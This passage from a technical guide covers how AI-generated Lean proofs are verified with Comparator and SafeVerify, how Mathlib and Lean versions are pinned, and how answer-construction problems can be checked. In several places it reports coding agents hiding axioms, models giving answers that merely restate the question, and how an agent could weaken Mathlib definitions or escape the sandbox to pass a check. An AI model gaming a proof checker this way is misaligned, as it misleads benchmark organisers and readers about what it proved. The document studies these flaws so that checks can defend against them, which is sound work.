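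| landrun and lean4export are in the system's search path | Comparator calls both programs |
| landrun works correctly, and the Solution does not exploit a bug in it to escape | Code outside the sandbox could change the Challenge or Comparator |
| The Lean kernel is correct, or with nanoda, at least one of the two kernels is | A faulty kernel could accept an invalid proof |
| The user who runs Comparator has no administrator rights | Code that escaped would presumably inherit those rights |

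The first assumption affects nearly everyone who uses Mathlib, because most people download compiled files with `lake exe cache get` instead of compiling Mathlib themselves. The documentation allows this before a check if the user trusts the cache not to contain altered definitions. The kernel rechecks the proof of every Mathlib lemma that the Solution uses, so a false lemma in the cache would be less of a problem. But the kernel can't detect an altered definition, because one may still be valid Lean.

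In the first README, this assumption allowed only `Solution.lean` itself to come from a malicious party. The current version requires only that the build file and the Challenge's imports be trustworthy, so the Solution can import other files by the same prover. *Lean Eval* uses this to let solvers add as many Lean files as they like in a folder next to their `Submission.lean`, while the Challenge, the Solution file, the configuration and the build file stay fixed. lean4export follows a proof through all these files, so the kernel also rechecks lemmas in the solver's helper files. SafeVerify would load such files without checking them.

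### The rule against compiling the Solution first

The second assumption worried Boris Alexeev, who has worked on many Erdős problems with AI systems. He checked his proofs by hand or with his own script, which he called "definitely easily exploitable", and he was interested in something better. But he often worked on parts of a solution for a long time before finishing it, so he had nearly always compiled it already. He supposed that Comparator would still be all right if there was no adversary, but the assumption made him hesitate.

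Rute thought the documentation was written for the case where an independent person writes the Challenge and keeps it somewhere safe, such as a GitHub repository. The prover can then compile the Solution as often as needed. For the purest check, someone combines the two files on a fresh machine that has never run the Solution outside a sandbox. Rute saw no reason for an author not to run Comparator at home too. Even if Alexeev wrote the Challenge afterwards and broke the rule, he would still get a short statement that people can inspect, along with a check of the match, the axioms and the proof.

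Chris Henson did not understand the hesitation, since one could delete the `.lake` directory or run the check in a fresh copy of the repository. A fresh copy is the better option. The rule protects the Challenge file, which is outside `.lake`, so deleting that directory would not undo a change to the file. A fresh copy restores it, as long as the earlier compilation has not damaged anything else on the machine.

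Böving confirmed that the rule is there to stop a tactic or other code from modifying files such as the Challenge. In December 2025, Rute believed that this was "beyond current AI and beyond almost all current Lean users". Böving said he could think of more sophisticated attacks. The manual has since become more cautious. The version for Lean 4.32 counts unaligned AI among the high-risk cases that call for Comparator, unlike the version for Lean 4.29. The documentation has also extended the rule from the Solution alone to any other potentially hostile file.

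The rule is mainly for anyone relying on the verdict. Alexeev can compile freely on his own computer and run Comparator there to find mistakes. A sceptical reader of his proof can then take the Challenge from a source that Alexeev's code could not have modified and run Comparator again on another machine.

### Running time and the part of Mathlib that Comparator rechecks

In October 2025, Böving timed Comparator on a proof about an Erdős problem that had appeared that day. With Mathlib's compiled files already downloaded, the check took 20 seconds on a desktop with an AMD Ryzen 9 7950X3D processor. Comparator used only one of the 16 cores because, Böving explained, the process is hard to parallelise. Kevin Buzzard, who had feared an hour, found 20 seconds acceptable for a one-time check. Böving agreed that this was fast enough for a final judge but thought it far too slow for training an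 AI model, where he guessed that a check should take about a second or less.

Rute also asked whether Comparator rechecks all of Mathlib in a kernel, and Böving answered "Totally". Taken literally, this can't be right. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, a page on a website that compares Lean kernels, a complete export of Mathlib has 112 million lines and takes up 5.9 GB. The official kernel took 33.7 minutes to check it, and nanoda took 16.0. Breitner described the Arena's machine as rather weak in February 2026, and Mathlib had probably grown since Böving's test. But these differences can hardly explain a factor of 100, especially as the 20 seconds also included building, exporting and parsing.

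lean4export writes out whole modules with their dependencies unless the user gives it a list of declarations. Comparator gives it such a list, so the export contains only the listed constants and what they depend on. A fault from December 2025 confirms that the replay covers no more than this. When Jason Gross ran Comparator on a very small project, the kernel stopped at `Quot.sound` because the constant `Eq`, on which that axiom relies, had not been added. Böving, at the Lean FRO, suspected the replay code from lean4checker and noted that the fault appears only in minimal projects, because in larger ones something else adds `Eq` first. If Comparator replayed the whole of Lean's core library, `Eq` would nearly always have been there.

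Böving's "Totally" is accurate in the sense that Comparator accepts no Mathlib lemma without checking it. If a proof uses a lemma from Mathlib, the kernel rechecks that lemma, the lemmas used in its proof, and so on down to the axioms. Comparator leaves out the rest of the library because it doesn't affect the verdict.

The running time therefore depends on how much mathematics a proof uses. Böving said that building, exporting and parsing generally take more time than the comparison and the kernel. This may change for very large proofs. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"* lists kernel times of 11.2 minutes for the `navier-stokes-euler` development and 3.6 minutes for `con-leche`, excluding building and exporting.

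### Installation and releases

Rute tried to install Comparator in December 2025 and found landrun the most burdensome requirement. Landrun is written in Go and needs a pure Linux system, and nothing else in the Lean ecosystem requires either. Users also have to compile landrun from its current source because, according to *Lean Eval*, the latest tagged release lacks fixes that Comparator's sandbox needs.

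A few days later, Hanson ran into problems that were mostly about versions. His first attempt failed because Lake did not know a target called `Challenge`, which Böving's build file fixed. Then lean4export failed to read `Challenge.olean` because of an "incompatible header". Böving explained that lean4export has to come from the same Lean release as the project. Hanson moved everything to the release candidate 4.27.0-rc1 and got the same error. Only going back to 4.26.0-rc2 helped, and he never found out why.

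Thomas Zhu, whose Seed-Prover team had used neither Comparator nor SafeVerify, suggested a tagged release of Comparator for every version of Lean. The next day Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, created the first tags for Comparator and lean4export and arranged for later Lean releases to produce them automatically. Reservoir, Lean's package index, now lists 33 versions of Comparator, the most recent being v4.35.0 from October 2026. AXLE, the Axiom cloud service by Xin and colleagues, has not kept up with these releases. It offers the Lean FRO's Comparator as a slower, more thorough alternative to its own check, but its documentation limits this option to Lean 4.21.0.

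Developers without a suitable Linux system can replace landrun with `fake-landrun.sh`, a script that comes with Comparator and runs everything without a sandbox. The instructions for the *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder*, a homework-marking program that confirms its verdicts with Comparator, warn against using the script on untrusted submissions. A passing verdict looks the same either way, so the recipient has to ask whether the check was sandboxed.

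When Rute asked in December 2025 who used Comparator, nobody in the thread reported using it regularly. By February 2026 Johan Commelin, a mathematician who contributes to Mathlib, was calling it the recommended way to verify AI-generated proofs. He was replying to Hatfield, whose benchmark had relied on a list of 19 forbidden words, a ban on compiler warnings and `#print axioms`. Hatfield had never heard of Comparator and said he would add it to the next version. *FormalQualBench*, where coding agents had hidden an axiom that a plain build did not reveal, now instructs its users to check all proofs with Comparator and landrun. Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalisation also uses Comparator to verify solutions automatically.

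## Keeping Lean, Mathlib and the statement fixed

Comparator and SafeVerify can show that a reference and a submission state the same theorem under one copy of Lean and Mathlib. If that copy is newer than the one the reference's author used, the meaning of both files may have changed in the same way, and the comparison would not detect it. A complete reference therefore consists of a text, a Lean release and the exact version of every library the text imports.

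When Mathlib's maintainers rename a lemma, generalise a definition or add an instance, an old file may stop compiling. It may instead compile to a different explicit term with the same meaning, or to a different theorem.

If a file stops compiling, someone has to fix it, but no one is misled. In May 2025, Kim Morrison was trying to upgrade Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems stated in Lean, to Lean 4.18.0. Morrison reported in a thread in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) that proofs generated by DeepMind's prover AlphaProof broke on that release, while the original proofs they had replaced still worked. The AlphaProof proofs were the only real obstacle to the upgrade.

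### From "infinitely differentiable" to "analytic"

A Mathlib change from late 2024 altered the meaning of some benchmark statements, though they still compiled. Mathlib expresses smoothness with the predicate `ContDiff 𝕜 n f`, which means that `f` is `n` times continuously differentiable over the field `𝕜`. The exponent `n` used to range over `ℕ∞`, the natural numbers plus infinity. In Lean, `⊤` denotes the largest element of such a type, so `ContDiff ℝ ⊤ f` meant that `f` is infinitely differentiable.

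Gouëzel (2024), in *Integrate analytic functions in the smooth hierarchy*, proposed to cover analytic functions as well, which are the functions that a convergent power series represents near every point. Differential geometry needs second derivatives that do not depend on the order of differentiation. Over the real or complex numbers, two continuous derivatives are enough for this, but over a general normed field it holds only for analytic functions. Gouëzel therefore changed the type of `n` to `WithTop ℕ∞`, which has one more element above infinity:

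```
older Mathlib:   0 < 1 < 2 < ... < ∞          ⊤ is ∞: infinitely differentiable
newer Mathlib:   0 < 1 < 2 < ... < ∞ < ω      ⊤ is ω: analytic
```

Lean infers the type of `⊤` from context, so once the exponent in `ContDiff` had type `WithTop ℕ∞`, `⊤` meant ω. Mathlib's documentation from shortly before the final step still describes ω as a placeholder equivalent to ordinary smoothness. The later page *Higher differentiability* defines C^ω functions as analytic functions. Loogle, a search engine for Lean libraries, shows the new exponent type in the current signature of `ContDiff` and finds 343 declarations that mention `ContDiff`.

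An early version of PutnamBench contains this statement of problem A4 from 1992:

```lean
theorem putnam_1992_a4 (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (hfdiff : ContDiff ℝ ⊤ f)
    (hf : ∀ n : ℕ, n > 0 → f (1 / n) = n ^ 2 / (n ^ 2 + 1)) :
    ∀ k : ℕ, k > 0 → iteratedDeriv k f 0 = putnam_1992_a4_solution k := sorry
```

The original problem in *The 53rd William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (1992) asks for the derivatives at 0 of an infinitely differentiable `f` with these values. The function g(x) = 1/(1 + x²) has the required values, and its k-th derivative at 0 is 0 for odd k and (−1)^(k/2)·k! for even k. The main step is to show that every such `f` has the same derivatives at 0 as g.

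*53rd Putnam 1992* considers the difference h = f − g, which is zero at 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and shows that all derivatives of h are zero at 0. One way to show this is to use Rolle's theorem, which gives a zero of h′ between any two neighbouring zeros of h. So h′ also has zeros that approach 0, and by the same argument so do h″ and every later derivative. Since these derivatives are continuous, they are all zero at 0.

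If `f` is analytic, the problem is much easier. An analytic function whose zeros accumulate at a point of its domain is zero near that point. Applied to f − g, this shows that f equals g near 0, and the derivatives follow. The theorem is also weaker, because it covers fewer functions. For example, adding e^(−1/x²)·sin(π/x) to g, with the value 0 at x = 0, gives a function that has the required values at 1/n and is infinitely differentiable but not analytic. The statement covers this function under the older Mathlib but not under the newer one.

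A grader who compiles this reference with a recent Mathlib would accept a proof of the easier theorem. Both files contain the same `ContDiff` with the same exponent ω, so neither SafeVerify nor Comparator would report a mismatch. Writing `(⊤ : ℕ∞)` fixes this. In the older version, Lean would have chosen that exponent anyway, and in the newer one, Lean coerces it to infinity, not ω. Eltschig (2026) notes in *RFC* that Mathlib now has the notation `∞` for this infinity exponent and `ω` for the top element.

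The change did not affect every PutnamBench problem about smooth functions in this way. In problem A1 of 2014, `ContDiff ℝ ⊤ f` is redundant because another hypothesis sets f(x) = (1 − x + x²)eˣ, which is analytic. In problem B5 of 2008, `ContDiff ℝ 1 f` still means "continuously differentiable", but the `1` now has a different type, so the explicit terms differ. The effect is worst when `ContDiff ℝ ⊤` is in the conclusion of a theorem, because a true theorem can become false. For example, the function that equals e^(−1/x²) away from 0 and is 0 at 0 is infinitely differentiable but not analytic, so a theorem that states its smoothness as `ContDiff ℝ ⊤` is now false.

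The same change caused an error in other files. On 2 December 2024, Michael Stoll updated Mathlib in a project and found that a line about twice differentiable complex functions no longer compiled. The line used a lemma that required an exponent of the form `m + 1`, and Lean no longer recognised `2` as `1 + 1`. Stoll had to write `1 + 1` and change how the proof used the lemma's conclusion, which had gained a clause about analytic functions. Yury Kudryashov, who had reviewed the change, attributed the problem with `2` to a generalisation of that lemma rather than to the new meaning of `⊤`.

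In September 2024, in preparation for the same change, Gouëzel had renamed `AnalyticOn` to `AnalyticOnNhd` and given the name `AnalyticOn` to a weaker notion. Under the old definition, a power series had to represent the function in a whole neighbourhood of each point of the set. The new definition depends only on the function's values on the set. On the interval from 0 to 1, the absolute value |x| equals x, so it is analytic there in the new sense, but not in the old sense, because no power series represents |x| on both sides of 0. A statement that uses `AnalyticOn` with this interval can compile in both versions and be true in only one.

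Gouëzel's final change added 895 lines and removed 630, because anyone who modifies a basic definition has to repair everything in Mathlib that depends on it in the same change. This repair doesn't cover benchmarks outside Mathlib, so their maintainers have to notice the change themselves.

### The files that record the versions

Pinning means recording exact versions so that every run uses the same ones. A Lean project does this in three files.

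| File | What it records | What can change without it |
|---|---|---|
| `lean-toolchain` | One Lean release, for example `leanprover/lean4:v4.35.0` | The version manager elan falls back on the user's default release |
| `lakefile.toml` or `lakefile.lean` | The project's own libraries, the packages it requires, the version it requests for each, and compiler options | Lake cannot build the project |
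| `lake-manifest.json` | The exact commit of each required package, including packages that those packages require | Lake resolves the requested versions again, and a branch name may now point to a newer commit |

Lean's *Supported Platforms* page describes the first two files. The third, the manifest, is necessary because a lakefile may not specify an exact version. If it specifies Mathlib's main branch, Lake looks up the newest commit once and records its identifier in the manifest. Later builds use that commit until someone runs `lake update`, which repeats the lookup. For a reference, it is safer to specify a commit or release tag in the lakefile too, so that an unplanned `lake update` cannot change the Mathlib version.

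Compiler options in the lakefile can also affect a statement. One option lets Lean treat an undeclared variable as if it were introduced by a "for all" at the start of the statement. With this option on, a misspelt name can become a new variable instead of causing an error.

Each Mathlib commit specifies its Lean version in a `lean-toolchain` file. Other libraries add constraints. Some problems in *Lean Eval*, for example, import a library called Tau Ceti, so the project must use the same Lean release and Mathlib commit as Tau Ceti, and a script checks that it does.

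### The Mathlib cache

Most users run `lake exe cache get` instead of compiling Mathlib. The command computes a key for each source file from its text, its imports and the versions in use, then downloads the compiled file stored under that key on Mathlib's servers. SAIR Foundation's *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, a competition on whether one algebraic equation implies another, downloads about 2 GB this way when setting up its Lean judge.

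The key prevents mix-ups between versions but does not prove that the stored file came from that source text. Anyone who uses the cache assumes that the servers compiled the published source with an unmodified Lean and that nobody has replaced a file since.

The Lean FRO's instructions for Comparator warn about altered definitions. If the stored `ContDiff` ignored its exponent and only required continuity, the Challenge and the Solution would both use the false definition, and Comparator would accept correct proofs about continuous functions. SafeVerify also requires the user to trust the library's theorems. To avoid trusting the cache, a user can compile Mathlib once from the pinned source and keep the result.

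SAIR Foundation promises contestants that the judge on their own computer returns the same verdict as the official one. This requires both judges to use the same Lean release and Mathlib version, which the repository pins. However, the judge stops after 300 seconds per proof, so a proof that needs nearly that long may pass on a fast machine and fail on a slow one.

### Why compiled files must match the release

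Each .olean file starts with a header that identifies the Lean build that wrote it. The layout of the data that follows can change between releases, so Lean checks the header and stops with the message "incompatible header" if it does not match. Release candidates count as separate releases, so v4.27.0 cannot load a file written by v4.27.0-rc1.

Comparator is prone to this error because the project's own toolchain compiles `Challenge.lean` and lean4export then has to read the result. The June 2026 instructions for *Lean Eval* explain that the message means a version mismatch or a leftover file from an earlier toolchain, never a problem with the proof. They advise rebuilding lean4export and Comparator with the project's toolchain and deleting the project's old build files. A leftover file may be why Hanson, in Rute's thread, kept getting the message. A grading script should report this error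 as a setup fault, since counting it as a rejection would lower a prover's score for no reason.

Release tags reduce the problem, because each tag marks a version of the tool for one Lean release. Reservoir lists 19 tags for Comparator from April to October 2026, which cover every release from 4.30.0 to 4.35.0 and their candidates, except the patch release 4.32.2. Reservoir does list a lean4export tag for 4.32.2, so a project on that release has a matching exporter, but its owner has to compile Comparator without a tag for that release.

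More recently, Lean's developers have put Comparator, the exporter and the second kernel nanoda into the toolchain. In the current version of Lean Eval, the command `lake comparator` starts all three, so the exporter always comes from the same release as the project. This setup also replaces the Linux sandbox landrun with bubblewrap, the only verification tool that users still have to install separately.

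SafeVerify reads .olean files directly and calls Lean's internal functions, which also change between releases. To check proofs that a company published for an older release, someone has to adapt the tool to that release. The *SafeVerify* README lists four such branches:

| Branch | Lean release | Proofs to check |
|---|---|---|
| `minif2f-deepseek-check` | 4.9.0 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2's solutions to miniF2F |
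| `seed-prover-check` | 4.14.0 | Seed-Prover's published solutions, including those to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad |
| `minif2f-kimina-check` | 4.15.0 | Solutions to miniF2F by the language model Kimina-Prover and its preview version |
| `abc-trinity-check` | 4.20.0 | A machine-written formalisation, by the system Trinity, of de Bruijn's bound on the abc conjecture |

These branches let users check the original proofs without editing them. But anyone using Lean 4.9.0 is also exposed to its bugs, including one that silently dropped some of DeepSeek's theorems. SafeVerify detects missing theorems, but it still relies on the 4.9.0 kernel.

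The choice of release also affects comparisons between provers. Mathlib changed `ContDiff` between the oldest of these releases, Lean 4.9.0 (mid-2024), and the newest, Lean 4.20.0 (mid-2025). If two provers receive the same PutnamBench text of the 1992 problem, one with each release, they work on different theorems. A leaderboard should therefore record the Lean release and Mathlib commit next to each result.

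### Checking an old proof against a new reference

When the prover used one version and the reference was written for another, someone has to port one of the files so that both use the same toolchain and libraries. Compiling each file with its own version and comparing the results does not work. SafeVerify cannot load .olean files from two releases in one run. Even exported text would often differ, and a strict comparison fails if the library has changed anywhere in the closure of the statement. For problem B5 of 2008, Comparator's rule would find different types for `ContDiff` and reject a valid proof.

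When a proof was written for a different version of Lean or Mathlib, it is safer to adapt the proof to the fixed version than to change the reference statement. If the repair introduces a mistake, the kernel rejects the proof or the comparison detects that its statement doesn't match the reference, so the worst outcome is a false rejection. A language model can do the repair because the repaired proof goes through the full check again.

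Moving the reference is riskier, because only a person checks the result. The moved statement can compile cleanly and still be wrong, as the 1992 problem shows. The person has to read the explicit statement in both versions and compare the definitions it uses. lean4export can help by writing out the statement's closure under each version, but many of the differences will be harmless changes deep inside Mathlib. If a definition is in doubt, proving a theorem about it in the new version can settle its meaning, for instance that `ContDiff ℝ (⊤ : ℕ∞) f` holds exactly when `f` is `n` times continuously differentiable for every natural number `n`.

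Suppose a prover solved the 1992 problem with the older Mathlib and the reference now has the meaning "analytic". The old proof covers all infinitely differentiable functions, so it establishes more than the new reference requires. After repairing the proof for the new version, its author can add a short connecting theorem:

```lean
theorem ported (f : ℝ → ℝ) (h : ContDiff ℝ (⊤ : ℕ∞) f) ... := ...  -- old proof, repaired
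theorem putnam_1992_a4 (f : ℝ → ℝ) (h : ContDiff ℝ ⊤ f) ... :=
  ported f (h.of_le le_top) ...
```

The term `h.of_le le_top` derives infinite differentiability from analyticity, but the converse fails. If a proof for the newer Mathlib depends on `f` being analytic, no connecting line can turn it into a proof of the older statement, and the prover has to find a new argument.

This question comes up continually for Lean Eval because it supports two configurations, currently Lean 4.35.0 and the release candidate 4.36.0-rc2, each with its own Mathlib commit. Its automatic tests require every problem statement to compile on both without unexpected warnings, but they do not check that the statement means the same thing on both. A line such as `ContDiff ℝ ⊤ f` would probably have passed such a test both before and after the 2024 change.

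Axiom's hosted copy of the Lean FRO's Comparator runs only on Lean 4.21.0 and ignores the version a user requests. Its documentation warns that code for other versions may fail because of differences in syntax and library functions. A statement written for another version may also compile but mean something different, and the verdict applies only to its meaning under Lean 4.21.0 and the accompanying Mathlib.

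### Keeping the trusted copies away from the prover

Version files are useful only if the prover cannot edit them or the library they point to. An AI agent usually has a command line and a complete Lean installation, so it could change a Mathlib definition in its own copy, deliberately or while trying to get something to compile. If it weakened the definition of a prime number to "at least 2", a proof that there are infinitely many twin primes would compile in its workspace.

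In OEIS Open, Adamczewski prevents this by letting only the submission's source text leave the agent's container. The compile container has its own clean Lean and the usual definition of a prime, so the twin-prime proof fails there. Code in the submission could still alter Mathlib in the compile container while Lean runs it, and the altered library might then accept the proof. The third container, the scorer, protects against this. The compiled .olean file refers to Mathlib's constants by name, and SafeVerify looks them up in the scorer's copy of the library, which the submission's code has never touched, so the replay would reject the twin-prime proof. SafeVerify's unchecked imports are also much less of a concern, since they come from the organiser's installation.

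*FrontierMath Erdős* needs only two containers because it uses Comparator, which sandboxes the compilation itself. The agent works in the first container, and again only Lean source leaves it. The second has a pristine Lean toolchain, and Comparator compiles and checks the submission there. If the submission's code changed the compiled Mathlib in the second container, the comparison would still show the different definition of a prime, because Comparator would already have exported the reference. The changed files could affect the next submission if an organiser reused the container, because Comparator would compile the next reference with them. The benchmark avoids this by giving every attempt its own two containers.

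Lean Eval also has to accept work from outsiders who develop their proofs on their own machines, so it draws the line between files. Its authors write each problem once in a shared module, and a program generates a separate project for it. In that project, the solver owns `Submission.lean` and the `Submission` folder, and the remaining files are trusted. For a problem about 2 + 2, the trusted bridge file `Solution.lean` would look roughly like this:

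```lean
import Submission

theorem two_plus_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := Submission.two_plus_two
```

The solver never has to copy the statement, which removes a common source of mismatches. The division is not quite strict, because the project's validator for direct changes to the repository still accepts edits to `Solution.lean`. These edits do not affect soundness, because Comparator treats the Solution as untrusted and compares it with the Challenge.

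The solver can choose either of the two supported toolchains but cannot supply another. The submission service uses the solver's `lean-toolchain` file only to select an approved configuration, which determines the versions of Mathlib and the other packages. While Comparator runs, the sandbox makes the shared package cache read-only, so one submission cannot alter Mathlib for the next. The program that starts Comparator also removes the project's directories from the program search path, so a submission cannot substitute its own version of a checking tool. An installer verifies a checksum before it sets up the sandboxing tool, bubblewrap 0.12.0.

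Solvers may use the libraries Lean Pool, CFSG and Stacks in addition to Mathlib. Problem statements may not import them, and the program that generates the projects rejects any statement that does. A changed definition in one of these libraries can therefore break a solver's proof but cannot change the meaning of the Challenge. The current version of Stacks and Lean Eval's stable configuration both use Lean 4.35.0 but different Mathlib commits, so imports from Stacks fail until someone publishes a matching build. The setup script stops with an error instead of starting a long recompilation.

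| Change to a dependency | OEIS Open | *FrontierMath Erdős* | Lean Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solver edits Mathlib or Lean in their own workspace | Clean copy in the compile container | Clean copy in the comparator container | Approved configuration on the server |
| Code in the submission alters the compiled Mathlib during the build | Separate copy in the scorer container | Reference exported before the submission's build; definitions compared afterwards | Package cache read-only during the check |
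| The solver adds a library of their own | Only the submission's source leaves the agent container | Only the submission's source leaves the agent container | Allowed as source in the `Submission` folder, where it cannot affect the Challenge |
| The organiser moves to a Mathlib version with a changed definition | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped; tests only confirm that the statements compile |

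Lean Eval at least makes the change in the last row traceable. Each problem's statement has a revision number, which the service takes from a protected catalogue and not from the solver. The service also records the toolchain and exact benchmark commit for every result, so a reader who doubts an old result can rebuild the theorem that the solver proved.

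## Problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof

Fixing the versions of Lean and Mathlib settles the meaning of a complete statement, but some statements are incomplete on purpose. A problem that says "determine" or "construct" asks the prover for an object as well as a proof about it. Sun, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Formally Solving Answer-Construction Problems in Lean*, counted 346 such problems among the 672 in PutnamBench. The reference has to leave a definition open, which Comparator's documentation calls a definition hole. The Lean FRO gives this example:

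```lean
-- Challenge
def large : Nat := sorry
theorem large_lt : 37 < large := sorry

-- Solution
def large : Nat := 38
theorem large_lt : 37 < large := by decide
```

The theorem has the type `37 < large` in both files. But the matching rule also compares the definitions that the statement uses, and the body of `large` is `sorry` in one file and 38 in the other. Under the plain rule nobody could solve this problem, because only `sorry` matches, and `sorry` fails the axiom check.

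Comparator originally had this limitation. In the October 2025 thread that Rute started, Joseph Myers asked whether it could handle "determine" problems. Böving answered that it would reject them because the definition of a constant used in the theorem had changed. He suggested either exempting a list of definitions from the comparison or rephrasing the problem so that it has no open definition. Comparator now has such a list.

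### Which definitions the solver may change

SafeVerify works out the exceptions itself, from which definitions in the target depend on `sorry`, so 38 passes. As with `quadruple` earlier, this includes complete definitions that mention the hole. In a problem that asks for an answer, this can remove the content of the theorem:

```lean
-- target
def large : Nat := sorry
def Bound : Prop := 37 < large
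theorem large_lt : Bound := sorry

-- submission
def large : Nat := 0
def Bound : Prop := True
theorem large_lt : Bound := trivial
```

`Bound` is complete in the target, but its body mentions `large`, so the solver may replace `Bound`. The theorem has the type `Bound` in both files, and the proof is valid. By the rules in the *SafeVerify* README, this submission should pass, although 0 is not greater than 37. Giving `Bound` the number as an argument, as with `twice` earlier, fixes this flaw.

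In Comparator, the person who sets the problem lists the holes in the configuration file:

```json
"theorem_names": ["large_lt"],
"definition_names": ["large"]
```

For each definition on the second list, Comparator checks that the name, type, universe levels and safety level match in both files. The safety level records whether the author marked the definition `unsafe` or `partial`. Comparator also checks that the kernel accepts the definition and that it uses only permitted axioms, but it does not compare the body. Any number above 37 would therefore pass. `Bound` is not on the list, so Comparator should reject its altered version.

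The explicit list is the safer design. If a problem setter forgets to list a hole, Comparator rejects every solution, so someone will soon notice. If a problem setter overlooks that a definition depends on a hole, SafeVerify becomes more permissive without warning.

### Answers that restate the question

Comparator's documentation warns that solvers can game many problems with holes, and gives this example:

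```lean
-- Challenge
def ChallengeSolution : Prop := sorry
theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ ChallengeSolution := sorry

-- Solution
def ChallengeSolution : Prop := RiemannHypothesis
theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ ChallengeSolution := Iff.rfl
```

The problem setter wanted `True` or `False`, but the solver answers with the Riemann hypothesis itself and proves only that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. Both definitions have the type `Prop` and the proof is valid, so Comparator accepts it. The documentation therefore requires an additional verifier, "potentially human", for every solution that fills a hole.

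Giving the hole a narrower type does not guarantee a usable answer. Even if the type is `Bool`, which has only the values `true` and `false`, a solver can use the classical instance that decides any proposition to define the answer as `decide RiemannHypothesis`. This is a legal element of `Bool`, but nobody can compute which one.

Language models produce many answers that only restate the question. A problem from the 2026 AIME, an American high-school competition, asks for the smallest possible side of a certain triangle with whole-number sides. The answer is 245. Sun and colleagues state the problem in Lean as `∃ answer : ℕ, IsLeast Property answer`, where `Property` is the set of possible lengths. Lean accepts a proof with the answer 245, but also one with the answer `sInf Property`, which means "the smallest number in `Property`". The second proof only has to show that at least one such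 triangle exists, because every nonempty set of natural numbers has a smallest element.

When Sun and colleagues asked models for the answer and the proof together, most of the proofs that compiled had an unacceptable answer:

| Model | PutnamBench (346 problems): genuine | PutnamBench: unacceptable answer | 2026 competitions (75 problems): genuine | 2026 competitions: unacceptable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
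| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 134 | 13 | 19 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 7 | 99 | 7 | 18 |

Counting every compiled proof as a solution would have credited GPT-5.4 with 142 PutnamBench problems instead of 8. SafeVerify and Comparator would not have corrected the figure, since these proofs do establish the statement as written.

How much a solver gains by restating the problem as its answer depends on the problem. If the problem asks for the smallest number or all numbers with a property, the solver can usually define the answer straight from that description. The solver gains little when the hard part is showing that an object exists, because Lean's axiom of choice can turn "some object with this property" into a definition only after a proof that there is one.

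### Ways to constrain the answer

The most general remedy is for a person to read the answer. Myers's example of a problem that needs this is Problem 4 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It concerns infinite sequences of positive integers in which each term is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the term before, and every term has at least three proper divisors. Contestants had to determine all possible first terms. These are the numbers 6 · 12ᵉ · b, where e is any natural number and b has no factor 2 or 5. A solver could write the set in either of these ways, among many others:

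```lean
{N : ℕ | ∃ e b, Nat.Coprime b 10 ∧ N = 6 * 12 ^ e * b}
{N : ℕ | Odd (padicValNat 2 N) ∧ padicValNat 2 N < 2 * padicValNat 3 N ∧ ¬ 5 ∣ N}
```

The second version describes the same numbers by how often 2 and 3 divide them. Both versions are legitimate answers, but "the set of all first terms of such sequences" is not, because it repeats the question. Some answers fall in between. Every such sequence eventually becomes constant, so "the numbers from which the rule eventually reaches a constant value" is correct and takes some work to prove, but an examiner is unlikely to accept it as a full solution. Lean cannot check whether an answer is explicit enough, so a reviewer has to judge each submission. This is slow, and two reviewers may disagree.

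Myers described a sensible order, in which the reviewer checks that the claimed answer is legitimate and copies it into the Challenge before the verifier runs. The Challenge then has no hole, so the usual matching rule applies in full and also catches altered notation in the answer. If the answer uses the solver's own helper definitions, the reviewer has to read and copy those too.

The answer needs no review if it has one canonical form, such as a numeral. For the AIME problem, the organiser can keep a Challenge with `def answer : ℕ := 245`, show solvers a version with a hole, and tell them to write a plain numeral. Comparator compares the two syntactically, so it rejects both `sInf Property` and `240 + 5`. However, the organiser has to know the answer in advance, and the method fails for sets and functions, which rarely have a single standard form.

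The reference must also fix the type of the answer. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper about Google DeepMind's collection of open problems, gives the example `1 / 2 * 2 = sorry`. The equation is true with the natural number 0 in place of `sorry`, because division then rounds down, but it is also true with the rational number 1, because Lean then reads the left side as fractions. The collection avoids this ambiguity with a separate definition such as `def foo.answer : ℚ := sorry`, which fixes the type before anyone supplies a value. When the answer is known, the definition contains it, and an organiser can replace it with `sorry` to test a prover without changing the theorem.

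If a problem has many legitimate answers, a program can at least restrict the constants an answer may use. Sun and colleagues give each problem a list of allowed constants. The list contains only numerals for AIME problems, adds elementary arithmetic for some other competitions, and includes functions such as factorial and sine for Putnam problems. The check rejects `sInf Property` because `sInf` and several constants inside `Property` are not on the list.

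Problem A1 of the 1990 Putnam competition shows why this is useful. It defines a sequence by a recurrence and asks for a formula that is the sum of two "well-known" sequences, n! and 2ⁿ. A solver could define the original sequence in Lean and submit it with the zero sequence. Their sum is correct, but the solver's new constant is not on the list.

Such lists are hard to write. For 45 of the 346 PutnamBench problems, the automatically chosen list did not cover the known answer, and the team had to correct it by hand. The check also ignores instances, which matters for untrusted files because every numeral contains one. A submission could declare an instance that makes `245` stand for `sInf Property`. Sun and colleagues inspected the accepted solutions themselves and found no circular answers.

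Böving's other remedy, which Carneiro had also suggested, was to pack the object and its property into one type:

```lean
def large : { n : Nat // 37 < n } := ⟨38, by decide⟩
```

Packing solves the matching problem, since the checker only has to compare the type. It does not prevent answers that merely restate the question, because `sInf Property` fits into the pair as easily as 245 does. In the version with `∃`, a reviewer also has to search the proof for the answer. Packing is awkward or impossible when there are several definitions or universe levels, as Rute and Carneiro found.

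Finally, the problem setter can write the answer into the reference that solvers see. This leaves a pure proof task, which both tools handle without exceptions, but the solver no longer has to find the answer. Sun and colleagues counted 33 results on PutnamBench's Lean leaderboard for the version with answers and only 2 for the version without them.

The loss may be small for competition problems. GPT-5.4 alone found 58 of the 75 answers to the 2026 problems, but it produced both an acceptable answer and a proof for only 13. These problems postdate the model's training data, so it could not have memorised the answers. For an open problem, though, no one can write the answer in advance.

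### Proving a statement or its negation

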